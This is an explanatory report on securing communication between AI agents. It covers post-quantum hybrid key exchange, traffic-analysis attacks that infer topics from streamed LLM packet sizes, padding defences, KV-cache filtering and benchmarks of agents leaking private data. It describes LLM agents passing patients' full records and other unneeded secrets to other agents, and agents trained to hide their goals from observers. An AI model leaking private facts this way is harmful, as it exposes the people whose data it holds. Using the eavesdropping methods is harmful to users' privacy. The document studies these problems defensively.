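TLS lets Alice and Bob negotiate which algorithms to use, so designers can replace one without changing the rest of the protocol. They can also combine two. Google urges websites to adopt a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, which derives the final key from both an elliptic-curve key agreement and an ML-KEM key agreement, so Eve has to break both to read the messages. ML-KEM would still protect the traffic if the secret elliptic-curve weakness turned out to affect X25519, and X25519 would still protect it if somebody broke ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. Only ML-KEM would protect it against a large quantum computer, which is one reason the review group recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

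The change takes time. About one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority that Chrome will stop trusting in March, though Hurst expects nearly all to expire before then. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Reports differ on the deadline for federal agencies in general. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that an executive order moved it from 2035 to 2030. According to Matishak and Martin, the order kept 2035 as the final date but requires the most important systems to switch their key agreement by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their migrations forward to the first half of 2027.

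Agents on a single team can use a simpler method, symmetric encryption alone, if their designer can install a secret 256-bit key in each pair. Discoveries about elliptic curves or lattices would then not affect the security of their messages. But a hundred agents would need 4,950 such keys, and anyone who stole one could decrypt everything its pair had ever sent.

### Are the assumptions still worth relying on?

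The discoveries of 2026 are a reason to be less confident in public-key cryptography. AI systems found weaknesses that experts had missed in two years of reviewing HAWK and four decades of reviewing elliptic curves. Fluri and colleagues note that breaking one widely used scheme breaks every system built on it and may also expose past messages. Anthropic adds that many ciphers in use have received less scrutiny than they deserve and may contain weaknesses that language models will soon find.

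The same events also support the opposite view. Wetmore, who writes for the security company Entrust, argues that HAWK's withdrawal showed the evaluation process working as intended, because somebody found the flaw before anyone depended on the scheme. Before AI was involved, researchers had done the same with SIKE, which reached the fourth round of an earlier NIST competition before they broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, a view that Anthropic and OpenAI cite in defence of their testing.

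The optimistic view is convincing for authentication, since Bob can get a new certificate and the old one stops working, but less so for confidentiality. If Eve recorded a conversation in 2025, replacing the key agreement in 2027 does not protect it. Patient records that must stay secret for fifty years need an algorithm that will survive fifty years of cryptanalysis, and the AI results make that survival harder to predict. The optimistic view also depends on open scrutiny, which is limited when attacks are kept secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their methods, and the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research at AI companies, according to a Reuters report that Tangermann cites. Withholding an attack gives people time to migrate, but it also prevents outside cryptographers from checking which curves are safe.

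This uncertainty is no reason to prefer learned ciphers. They have no reduction to a named problem, so a designer cannot tell which mathematical discovery would break them. Every training run also produces a different cipher, so an analysis of one may not apply to the next. Because of this variety, a single discovery might not break them all, but designers can get that protection more reliably by combining two prescribed schemes. Language models could attack a learned cipher for a fraction of what specialists would cost, but if an attack succeeded, retraining would only replace the broken cipher with another that nobody had studied.

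## What can an eavesdropper learn from encrypted traffic?

Encryption hides the content of Alice's messages, but not how long they are, when she sends them or who receives them. The definitions of secrecy allow for this by making Eve choose messages of equal length in the two-message game, because otherwise she could usually tell their ciphertexts apart by size. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that modern TLS produces ciphertexts as long as the plaintext plus a constant. The same is true of a one-time pad. To hide length completely, Alice would have to make every message as long as the longest one she might ever send.

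Language models expose more than most software because they generate text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Many services stream each token as soon as it is ready, so Eve sees the length of nearly every word instead of only the total length of the message.

### Reading word lengths

Suppose a clinic's agent streams a test result to a hospital's agent. Each packet carries one token and 100 bytes of fixed overhead:

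| Packet size in bytes | 103 | 108 | 107 | 109 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size without overhead | 3 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Token | The | patient | tested | positive | . |

Eve sees only the packet sizes, but she can work out the overhead by using the same service herself. A token normally includes the space before the word, so "patient" takes eight characters. The final 1 must be punctuation, since even "a" takes two characters with its space.

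Eve can't infer the result from these sizes, because "positive" and "negative" are equally long. But if the clinic's agent contacts a specialist's agent two seconds later, which it does only after positive results, she learns that the result was positive.

Many sentences can fit the same sequence of lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, describe a sentence missing two nouns, one of four letters and one of five, that can be completed in almost 800,000 ways. They trained language models to turn lengths into the most plausible English. On 10,000 GPT-4 responses, the attack got the topic of the opening sentence right 55 per cent of the time and reconstructed 29 per cent of opening sentences almost exactly. For whole responses, the figures were 38 and 5 per cent.

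The researchers used a generous standard for a correct topic. They counted it as a success when the attack reconstructed a sentence about foods that help with mental focus and productivity as one about foods that help with weight loss and inflammation. The attack also relied on the assistant's stock phrases. When the researchers trained their model on ordinary text instead of GPT-4 responses, its success rate on opening sentences fell from 55 to 5 per cent. The need for the assistant's responses offers little protection, because Eve can collect them by becoming a customer.

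### Recognising a topic

Eve may be able to tell what a conversation is about without reading the words. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether she could pick out conversations about one subject, the legality of money laundering. With a language model's help, they wrote 100 versions of a question about it and put each to 28 commercial models up to 100 times. They also gave the models about 11,700 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

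Such a classifier's recall is the share of target conversations it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target. The researchers' main score averages precision over all levels of recall. Random flagging would score a little under 50 per cent on their data. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the topic is. This table assumes a recall of 50 per cent:

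| Harmless conversations flagged | Precision with 10 harmless conversations per target | Precision with 10,000 harmless conversations per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2,340 | 99% | 10.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 83% |

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to the 10,000-to-1 case. They report 100 per cent precision at 20 per cent recall for 17 models, and at 50 per cent recall for eight of those. Microsoft's blog post about the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes this as "no false alarms" but warns that the estimates are projections from limited data.

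The warning matters because, judging by the published figures, each test included only about 2,340 harmless conversations, and "100 per cent" means no false alarms among those. A single false alarm would have reduced the projected precision at 50 per cent recall to 10.5 per cent, the figure reported for four of the models. Even with none, the true false-alarm rate could easily be one in 1,000, and precision at 20 per cent recall would then be 2 per cent. The study shows that the traffic reveals the topic, but its tests were too small to show that Eve could search a whole country's traffic for it.

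Agents are easier targets in this respect. A hospital's diagnostic agent might handle only a few dozen kinds of request, so the kind Eve is looking for may make up one in ten requests instead of one in 10,000. She can also watch the same agents for months and combine many weak clues.

### Recognising agents and their tasks

Each tool an agent uses also leaves its own pattern in the traffic. When an agent makes an image, for example, a short text description comes first, then a pause, then a large burst of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 popular customised versions of ChatGPT. Their classifier identified the agent with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.87 out of 1, and 0.85 when the traffic included agents outside the 50.

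The researchers then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. Among 49 real participants, the first guess was the right category 46 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for always naming the group's most common category. This is better evidence of a leak than the top three guesses, which included the right category 69 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always naming the group's three most common categories. The participants only reported which agents they would use, and the researchers simulated the traffic classifier's errors.

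Teams of agents produce even more traffic to analyse. *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that they generate further requests themselves as they reason, retry and consult each other. If a clinic's agent calls an oncology agent, then a pharmacy agent and then an insurer's agent, the order of these calls reveals a lot about the patient, even if Eve cannot read the messages.

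Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured this kind of leak. Teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, fixing software bugs and clinical reasoning. In some teams, every agent could talk to every other. In the rest, all communication went through a central planner. The eavesdropper saw only the packets between the agents and their language model, without addresses, and had to name the kind of task:

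| What the eavesdropper could use | Agents all connected | Central planner |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes, timing, direction and order | 85% | 86% |
| The same without sizes | 54% | 59% |
| Traffic of one agent only | 66.5% | 78% |
| Nothing (random guess) | 10% | 10% |

So perfect padding would still leave the eavesdropper right more than half the time, because the rhythm of the work differs between tasks.

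The attack was easier in some ways than it would be in practice. The traffic never left the researchers' server, so there was no network noise. The eavesdropper also knew when each task began and ended, and that it was one of the ten kinds. But a real eavesdropper on the internet can normally see addresses, which show which agents call which services. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 existing methods on agents' traffic and found that they often failed to distinguish situations with similar traffic patterns.

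### Padding, batching and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, as served by OpenAI or Microsoft:

| Defence | Classifier's score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in jerks |
| Inserting dummy packets at random | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

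McDonald and Bar Or chose this model because it was both highly vulnerable and unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Another option is to add random delays, which would blur the timing but slow the reply. McDonald and Bar Or did not measure the effect of these delays, but they describe random padding and delays as weaker than sending packets of one size at a constant rate.

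Random padding is a weak defense because it averages out over many packets. Suppose each token gets between 0 and 15 extra characters, all equally likely. Eve then learns very little about a token from its packet. But over a reply of 200 tokens, the average padding is nearly always within one character of 7.5, so she can subtract 7.5 from the average padded length to estimate the average token length quite closely. Padding every packet to the same fixed size would hide token lengths, but not the number of packets or their timing.

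Even so, a modest drop in the score can matter when the target is rare. In the main experiment, Microsoft's GPT-4o mini scored 93.4 per cent, about the same as the padded score in the later test, and its projected precision in the 10,000-to-1 case was 2.3 per cent at 10 per cent recall. This supports Microsoft's judgement that, with its padding, the attack is no longer a practical risk, at least for rare topics and current classifiers.

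The network company Cloudflare introduced random padding after the attack by Weiss and colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI began adding random text of varying length to its streamed responses, in a field called "obfuscation", and Microsoft copied this. Mistral added a similar field, and xAI deployed a fix. Other companies declined to act or never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent several tokens at a time, though probably to reduce the number of packets and screen updates.

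A provider's defence protects only its own connection. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full protection in only one, the large companies' own chatbots. In some of the others, the provider pads or groups the tokens, but an application built on top of the model unpacks them and streams them to the user one by one. Eve can then listen to the connection between the application and the user. In the six deployments without full protection, a classifier picked the right topic out of ten between 73 and 98 per cent of the time.

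The same weakness could affect a chain of agents. If Alice pads her traffic to Bob but Bob streams his summary of her message to a third agent, Eve can learn about Alice's message from Bob's traffic.

### Attackers that adapt

In these studies, the eavesdropper is trained, while people design the defences. Trained eavesdroppers do much better at analysing encrypted traffic than at breaking ciphers. Each packet size or pause is a slight clue on its own, unlike a single bit of a parity, and training works well for combining such clues.

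A designer could also train the defence by adjusting padding and delays until a classifier fails. This would have the same weakness as Abadi and Andersen's ciphers, which leaked to newly trained eavesdroppers. Published results on language-model traffic suggest that a defence that beats one classifier may not beat another, but this evidence is indirect because the defences tested were specified in advance rather than trained.

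OpenAI's API used to send tokens in pairs, and Weiss and colleagues built an attack for that pattern. The attack stopped working when OpenAI switched to groups of varying size. Zhang, Wu and colleagues then trained a classifier on the new pattern, and it identified the topic of 73 per cent of medical conversations and 81 per cent of legal ones.

Pouryousef and colleagues found a similar difference between old and new classifiers. A classifier was right 83 per cent of the time when it was trained and tested on teams with the same communication structure, but only 52 per cent when it was trained on one structure and tested on the other. A team that reorganised itself would therefore look much safer until Eve collected examples of its new structure.

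They also tested classifiers that had to identify which of ten language models was running. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93 to 70 per cent, but that classifier had been trained on the original wording. In another test, they removed every packet-size feature and trained a new classifier on the rest. Its accuracy was still 96 per cent, because the lengths and sizes of bursts (runs of packets in one direction) carried much of the same information. They estimated that the data volumes of these bursts alone revealed 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the model.

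### Making every task look the same

The noninterference standard can cover traffic if Eve's view includes the time, size, sender and receiver of every packet. Let V be the complete record of these for one run. The agents' traffic is perfectly private if, for any two tasks a and b and any possible record v,

Pr(V = v | task a) = Pr(V = v | task b)

No classifier could then do better than a guess made without seeing the traffic, though the packets' contents would still need ordinary encryption. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) formalised leakage from language-model services with a related indistinguishability framework, and showed with an attack that real services are insecure under it.

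Agents can meet the specification by sending packets of one size on a fixed schedule and filling empty slots with dummy packets, much like Shannon's "blank" messages. They must keep sending after they finish the task, or an eavesdropper could tell how long it took. They must also send on time even when their processors are busy, because late packets would reveal heavy computation.

Sending fixed-size packets on a fixed schedule uses a lot of bandwidth. If each of five agents sends every other agent a 1,000-byte packet ten times a second, the team transmits about 17 gigabytes a day, even when the agents have no messages to send. Large messages are also slow at that rate, and a 100-megabyte KV cache would take almost three hours to send over one link. A faster schedule would shorten the wait but increase the traffic in proportion. McDonald and Bar Or mention a compromise called NetShaper, which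 reshapes traffic at regular intervals. It mathematically guarantees a limit on how much information leaks, and the operator can loosen that limit to reduce the overhead.

Designers can save much more by requiring equal traffic only for the tasks that Eve must not be able to tell apart. The clinic's agent, for example, could send one 1,000-byte packet to the hospital and another to the specialist at six every evening, whatever the test results. Eve would learn that the three work together, but not whether anyone had tested positive. The extra traffic would be negligible, but an urgent result might have to wait almost a day.

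## Can agents learn what to hide and stay useful?

Alice often wants to share part of what she knows and hide the rest, but the two parts may be related. Suppose a clinic's agent tells a scheduling agent how long each appointment should last. One patient in ten has a certain illness, and all of these patients need long appointments, as do one in five of the others. Out of 100 patients, 10 with the illness and 18 without it get long appointments. Anyone who sees that a patient has a long appointment can raise their estimate of the chance of illness from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent, even though the illness isn't in the message. The clinic could prevent this by booking long appointments for everyone, but it would then treat fewer patients.

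Let S be the secret, Y the answer that the receiver needs, and M the message after decryption. If the receiver can work out Y from M, then

I(S;M) ≥ I(S;Y)

because whoever can read M also learns Y. A message that does its job reveals at least as much about the secret as the answer itself does, and the most Alice can do is remove the rest. Encryption can reduce what Eve learns to zero, since Eve has no need of the answer, but it does not change what the receiver learns.

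### A public estimate and a better one for Bob

Abadi and Andersen also tested whether networks could learn which information to protect. They generated sets of four correlated, normally distributed numbers, A, B, C and D. Alice's network received A, B and C, and had to publish an estimate of D, called D-public, that revealed nothing about C. It also sent a ciphertext, which Bob used with a shared eight-bit key to estimate D more accurately. Eve saw both D-public and the ciphertext and tried to estimate C. In a real application, A, B and C might be facts about a person, and D a decision or recommendation.

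Alice can't solve this by simply ignoring C, because A and B are correlated with C and would give some of it away. She has to use C in order to cancel it out. Suppose each number has mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between C and D. If D* is the best estimate of D from A, B and C together, the best estimate that reveals nothing about C is

D-public = D* − ρC

This estimate is uncorrelated with C and, because the numbers are normally distributed, also independent of it. Its average squared error is ρ² higher than that of D*. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, hiding C increases the error by a quarter of D's variance, and no other method of hiding C could increase it by less.

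A designer could build the rest by hand. Alice would round C to one of 256 levels, XOR the level with the eight-bit key, and send the result. Bob would decrypt C and add ρC back to D-public to get D*, apart from a small rounding error. Eve would learn nothing about C, whatever her computing power. Abadi and Andersen acknowledged that an engineer would naturally separate the steps this way. They trained everything together to find out whether networks could learn selective hiding from a description of the goal alone.

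Alice and Bob's loss combined the squared errors of the two estimates of D with a penalty for leakage. The penalty was the absolute value of the covariance between Eve's estimate of C and the true C. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together, in this case over a batch of examples. Because of the absolute value, Alice and Bob gained nothing by making Eve consistently wrong, with her estimate falling as C rose.

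To judge the result, Abadi and Andersen trained a separate evaluator, "Blind Eve", which knew the distribution of C but saw neither D-public nor the ciphertext. Early in training, the real Eve's error was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than Blind Eve's, but this advantage then fell to zero. The public estimate's error became only slightly higher than Bob's, as expected from the ρ² term.

Matching Blind Eve shows only that Eve could not estimate C itself. If the ciphertext revealed the size of C but not its sign, Eve's best estimate would still be 0, like Blind Eve's. Abadi and Andersen also do not report testing this experiment with newly trained Eves, which always recovered more than chance in their main experiment.

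### Hiding a goal in behaviour

An agent can also give away a secret by what it does, as the predators in the chasing game would by running towards their targets. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to limit this leak. Their agent, Alice, knows which of several goals is worth a reward. An observer, whom they call Bob but who plays Eve's part here, has to infer the goal by watching. Alice's training maximises

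average reward + β × I(action; goal | state)

The second term measures how much information Alice's action gives about the goal to someone who can see where she is. A negative β penalises this information, so Alice learns to hide the goal. A positive β rewards it, which could make an agent's intentions clearer to a teammate or a human operator.

Strouse and colleagues calculate the term by comparing Alice's behaviour under the current goal with her average behaviour over all goals. Suppose two goals are equally likely, one to the left and one to the right. In a square where Alice always steps towards her goal, one step reveals 1 bit, which is enough to identify the goal, but in a square where she steps up for either goal, her step reveals nothing. Alice chooses each action from her goal and position alone, so the observer's total information over an episode is at most the sum of these per-step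 amounts. This limit doesn't apply to a secret split across several links, because the links together can reveal more than the sum of what each reveals separately.

Alice trains without the observer and has no model of it. This avoids the main weakness of adversarial training, which is overfitting to a particular opponent. The measure applies to observers of any ability, although a weak observer may learn less than the measure allows.

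The first test used a grid of five by five squares with possible goals in the two top corners. When Alice was penalised for revealing the goal, she went straight up and turned only when she had to. This path was just as short. Strouse and colleagues then froze her behaviour, trained ten new observers against each of five Alices, and kept the best observer for each. Those observers took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal than observers of an Alice trained to reveal it. When Alice was trained with no information term, observers' times fell in between, but closer to those for the revealing Alice.

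In the second test, Alice had to walk further to hide her goal. She could pick up a key that fitted only the correct door, or take a longer route to a master key that fitted both. The observer started closer to the doors, so it could win if it learned the goal early. Without a penalty, Alice always took the shorter route, and the observer beat or tied with her nearly every time. With the penalty, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and the observer then won or tied much less than half the time. In the other half, she did not learn this better strategy, even though the game was small.

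Both games have a handful of states and two goals. The goal is the only secret, so designers don't have to guess what the observer might want to know. With language-model agents, the private inputs are long texts that can leak in any form, so designers have gone back to training an opponent.

### Filtering a KV cache

LCGuard, the system by Asif and colleagues, applies adversarial training to agents that share KV caches. Before an agent sends a cache, a small learned transformation alters it. A decoder network tries to reconstruct the agent's private input from the altered cache. The two train in turns:

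1. With the transformation fixed, the decoder adjusts its parameters to lower its reconstruction loss.
2. With the decoder fixed, the transformation adjusts its parameters to lower the task loss minus β times the decoder's loss.

Here β sets how much usefulness the designer will give up for privacy. (The paper's summary formula has a plus sign where its step-by-step algorithm has a minus. The minus is correct, because a plus would reward the transformation for helping the decoder.) After training, the designer discards the decoder and keeps the transformation.

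LCGuard works as a filter. Nobody holds a key to recover the information it removes, so neither the receiving agent nor an eavesdropper can get it back, and the receiver has to do its work with what is left.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, in a chain of four agents. The tasks come from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of situations where an agent should keep something private. Helpfulness is scored from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if a language model judges that the reconstruction means the same as the private input.

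| Protection | Helpfulness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 87.1% |
| Agents trained to write discreet outputs | 0.612 | 84.5% |
| Random noise added to the cache | 0.285 | 33.2% |
| LCGuard, one link at a time | 0.650 | 25.9% |
| LCGuard, whole system | 0.710 | 21.6% |

Training agents to be discreet in their outputs hardly affects the attack, because the cache still holds everything the agent read. Adding noise protects the cache but damages useful content as well as private content. LCGuard loses far less helpfulness than noise, because its transformation can learn which changes do little harm to the task. It also keeps most of the speed gained by sharing caches. On another benchmark, sharing raw caches was 4.1 times as fast as sending text, and sharing filtered caches was 3.6 times as fast.

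#### One link or all of them

In the single-link version, each decoder reads one transmission, while in the whole-system version it reads all of them. Training against the whole system should be safer. A decoder that reads only one share of a split secret can't recover any of it, so training against that decoder doesn't push the transformation to remove the secret.

The measured advantage here is 4.3 percentage points, but the comparison isn't fair. Unless they state otherwise, Asif and colleagues set β to 0.25 for the single-link version and 0.5 for the whole-system version. In a separate test of the whole-system version, raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered attack success from 32 to 27 per cent, a slightly larger drop. The heavier penalty on leakage may therefore explain the entire difference in the table.

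What appears to be the same set-up scored 27 per cent in that separate test and 21.6 per cent in the main results, so differences of a few points mean little. For two other models, the paper reports identical helpfulness and attack figures for two different benchmarks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The large gap between protected and unprotected caches is more credible than any of the smaller differences.

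#### What the filter leaves in place

The transformation takes each key or value vector K in the cache and replaces it with

K + W₂ σ(W₁ K)

leaving out a step that rescales K first. The matrix W₁ compresses the vector to a quarter of its length, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W₂ expands the result to full length again. Asif and colleagues argue that this narrow middle stage limits how much detail gets through.

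But the narrow stage limits only the correction, which is added to the original vector. If the vectors have 4,096 numbers, the correction can vary in at most 1,024 independent directions, so the vector passes through unchanged in the other 3,072. With a vector of four numbers, for example, the transformation might change the first and leave the other three as they were. In a real cache, the unchanged directions are mixtures of many entries, but anyone who knows W₂ can separate these directions from the rest with ordinary linear algebra.

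By Kerckhoffs's principle, we should assume that Eve knows W₂. LCGuard then protects a private input only if the unchanged three quarters of the cache reveal nothing about it. None of the attacks that Asif and colleagues report uses W₂ in this way. Their decoders may have failed because the secrets were in the altered part, or because the alterations disrupted the decoding.

The loss may also be a weakness, because it rewards the transformation for raising the decoder's error without limit. Training could therefore make the decoder consistently wrong, and an attacker would only have to reverse its answers. Abadi and Andersen designed their loss to avoid this problem.

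Asif and colleagues did try decoders of different strengths:

| Decoder | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Two simple layers, reading an average of the cache | 28.5% |
| Two-layer transformer | 32.0% |
| Four-layer transformer | 36.5% |

The decoders' success rises with each step and shows no sign of levelling off. Asif and colleagues do not state whether they trained these decoders from scratch against a finished, frozen transformation, which is the test that matters. Even the strongest decoder is far smaller than the agents. A natural attacker would be another copy of Qwen3-4B, which could load the filtered cache as the receiving agent does and follow an instruction to repeat the patient's details. Asif and colleagues mention that earlier researchers extracted inputs from raw caches through instructions, but report no such attack on LCGuard. They acknowledge that LCGuard offers no formal guarantee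 and that the decoder's strength is only a proxy for the real risk.

### Attributes that came back

A much older experiment shows how much a newly trained attacker's results can differ from those of the attacker used in training. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to encode tweets as vectors and judge whether they were positive or negative. An adversary tried to predict from each vector whether the tweet's author was Black or white, using labels inferred from language and location, while the encoder was trained to make it fail. As in LCGuard, the encoder's loss was the task loss minus the adversary's loss. The data had equal numbers from both groups, so random guessing would be right half the time.

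| Who predicts the author's group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attacker, when the encoder trained without an adversary | 64.5% |
| Adversary, during training | 49.0% |
| New attacker, same tweets | 56.0% |
| New attacker, tweets not used in training | 59.7% |

The encoder appeared to have removed the attribute completely when tested against its own adversary, but a new attacker with the same architecture and data could still recover much of it. The same happened with gender and age, and on a second task.

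Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap by strengthening the adversary. For this attribute, making the adversary up to 27 times wider did not help, and neither did giving its loss more weight. At five times the normal weight, the network stopped learning to judge tweets at all. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new attacker's accuracy to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task. Some of these changes worked better for other attributes, but none removed the leak in every case.

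Elazar and Goldberg found that the attribute was just as easy to recover from the training tweets as from others, so the encoder had not simply failed to generalize. They found that rare words partly explained the leak. Tweets that attackers repeatedly classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets they could only guess at. A rare word gets few updates during training, so its link to one group can survive. Private inputs to agents contain many rare words, such as surnames, drug names and account numbers.

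#### Erasing a concept from a vector

Later researchers have studied the same problem under the name *concept erasure*. Some methods have been proven to work, but only against linear attackers, which base their prediction on a weighted sum of the vector's entries. A weighted sum doesn't reveal whether two bits match, and it can likewise fail to reveal whether two entries have the same sign, even when that always identifies the group.

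Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that existing methods are still vulnerable to nonlinear attackers. Their method removes the attribute gradually and measures how much usefulness is lost at each step. Less is lost with vectors from more capable models, which tend to keep different attributes better separated. That is mildly encouraging for agents built on newer models, although Asif and colleagues found that larger models' unprotected caches also reveal more.

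*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes another way to strengthen erasure, which is to keep only a chosen number of a vector's dimensions. The fewer dimensions the method keeps, the harder the attribute is to recover, and in some settings attackers do little better than chance. LCGuard, by contrast, leaves most dimensions untouched.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) comes closest to a guarantee against every attacker. The method trains an encoder to produce a code, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from the code plus the sensitive attribute. If the decoder can rebuild the vector perfectly and the code is statistically independent of the attribute, then under the paper's assumptions the code reveals nothing about the attribute to any attacker, linear or not, and keeps all the other information in the vector. D-public and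 C divide the information in the same way in the 2016 experiment, where adding C back recovers the full estimate.

The guarantee depends on independence across the whole population, but a designer can check it only on a finite sample. It also assumes someone has named the attribute in advance. That is reasonable for a person's gender, but less so for a patient's notes, where almost any sentence might be sensitive.

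### When the receiver should not know

Bob holds the key and can decrypt anything Alice sends him, so before encrypting a message she has to remove whatever he should not learn. Language-model agents often fail to remove this information.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, describe a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent before returning a clean appointment confirmation to the user. To measure how common this is, they wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical scenario contains 29 private facts, of which the task needs three. A coordinating agent shares the work with a second agent, and any appearance of a fact the task doesn't need counts as a leak.

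They ran the scenarios on five models, which gave 4,979 usable records:

| Where they looked | Records with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of the two-agent team | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |

Teams leaked less in their final answers than single agents did, but the agents in a team shared far too much with each other. In 41.7 per cent of all records, there was a leak inside the team but none in the final output, so an inspector who read only the outputs would have missed it. The models date from 2024, and their leak rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1 per cent of its internal exchanges and Mistral Large in 96.2 per cent.

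El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark measures *data minimisation*, the principle that even trusted parties should receive only what they need. They distinguish this from confidentiality, which concerns unauthorised outsiders, so these figures do not count secrets that reached an outsider. The benchmark is still relevant to confidentiality because every unnecessary copy is another place where an intruder might find the data.

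The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks without attackers, only 28 to 35 per cent of internal exchanges leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher overall figure to scenarios with attackers, but in their own breakdown, messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of the scenarios without an attacker and 66.3 per cent of those with a strong one.

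Instructing agents to respect privacy cut leaks in final outputs from 48 to 19 per cent, but cut leaks in internal messages only from 31 to 29 per cent. Software that cleans the final output had no effect on internal messages because it doesn't process them. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for internal messages. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. Most of the failures came in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data.

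#### Filtering by recipient

A filter can avoid some of those failures if it accounts for who will receive the message. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) studies cases in which one agent properly receives a fact and then forwards it to another that should not have it, with no compromised agent or attacker involved. The study ran 485 scenarios with teams of different sizes and structures. The overall leak rate stayed between about 61 and 63 per cent, but in some structures 52.2 per cent of cases exposed a fact to an agent that was not in the original two-agent team.

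Their filter, RECONS, looks for private facts in a message, checks whether this particular recipient may have them, and disguises or removes them only if not:

| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures that remain | Authorised disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | Not applicable |
| Remove every private fact | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS protects almost as well as removing everything, and it lets through more than four times as much of what the agents are entitled to share. Somebody has to write down who may know what, but that is much easier than listing every possible leak. The weak point is the first step, where the filter failed to detect the private fact in 95.5 per cent of the disclosures that remained. Agents tend to paraphrase, and in El Yagoubi and colleagues' data, searching for known markers and formats such as card numbers would have caught only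 18 per cent of the leaks.

#### When the task needs the secret

In some tasks, the outcome depends on the private facts. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiations between three to seven agents, who each have facts to protect. In one, officials and energy companies must agree on a renewable power project. One official needs a quick deal because of a data centre that is still secret, and would be in a weaker position if the others knew. The agents have ten rounds to accept a common proposal. Afterwards, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether each private fact has become wholly or partly clear.

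| Model | Private facts leaked, no instruction | Private facts leaked, told what to protect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Most leaks were partial. When told what to protect, GPT-5 fully disclosed 5 per cent of the facts and partly disclosed another 20 per cent. The agents rarely reached agreement, with or without that instruction. GPT-4 agreed most often, in 13.5 per cent of negotiations without the instruction and 9.2 per cent with it, while Claude and Llama never did. Models that leaked more also tended to satisfy more of the task's requirements, which Juneja and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between privacy and success.

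A comparison of five models is weak evidence for a trade-off, since the models differ in many other ways. MAGPIE's design may also exaggerate the trade-off. *PiSAs* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that every MAGPIE scenario can be solved once the private facts are known, and that withholding them is meant to block agreement. MAGPIE also applies a fixed penalty for revealing each fact, regardless of whether it would be appropriate for a particular recipient to know it.

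Still, any negotiation leaks some information. Suppose a buyer's secret limit is $700. If the buyer rejects $1,000 and $800 and accepts $600, the seller can infer, without being told, that the limit is at least $600 and below $800. The agents could instead compute a price from encrypted limits, so that the seller never sees the rejected offers. But the seller must learn the final price, and a price of $600 still reveals that the buyer was willing to pay at least that much.

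## Can learning and cryptography be combined?

Filters such as LCGuard learn what to remove from a message but cannot guarantee that it is gone. A standard cipher gives a much stronger guarantee, but somebody has to choose what to encrypt. An obvious way to combine them is to let training make that choice and leave the encryption to the cipher. However, Abadi and Andersen noted in 2016 that conventional ciphers are generally not differentiable, so designers who know how to encrypt would still have trouble training a network to learn what to encrypt.

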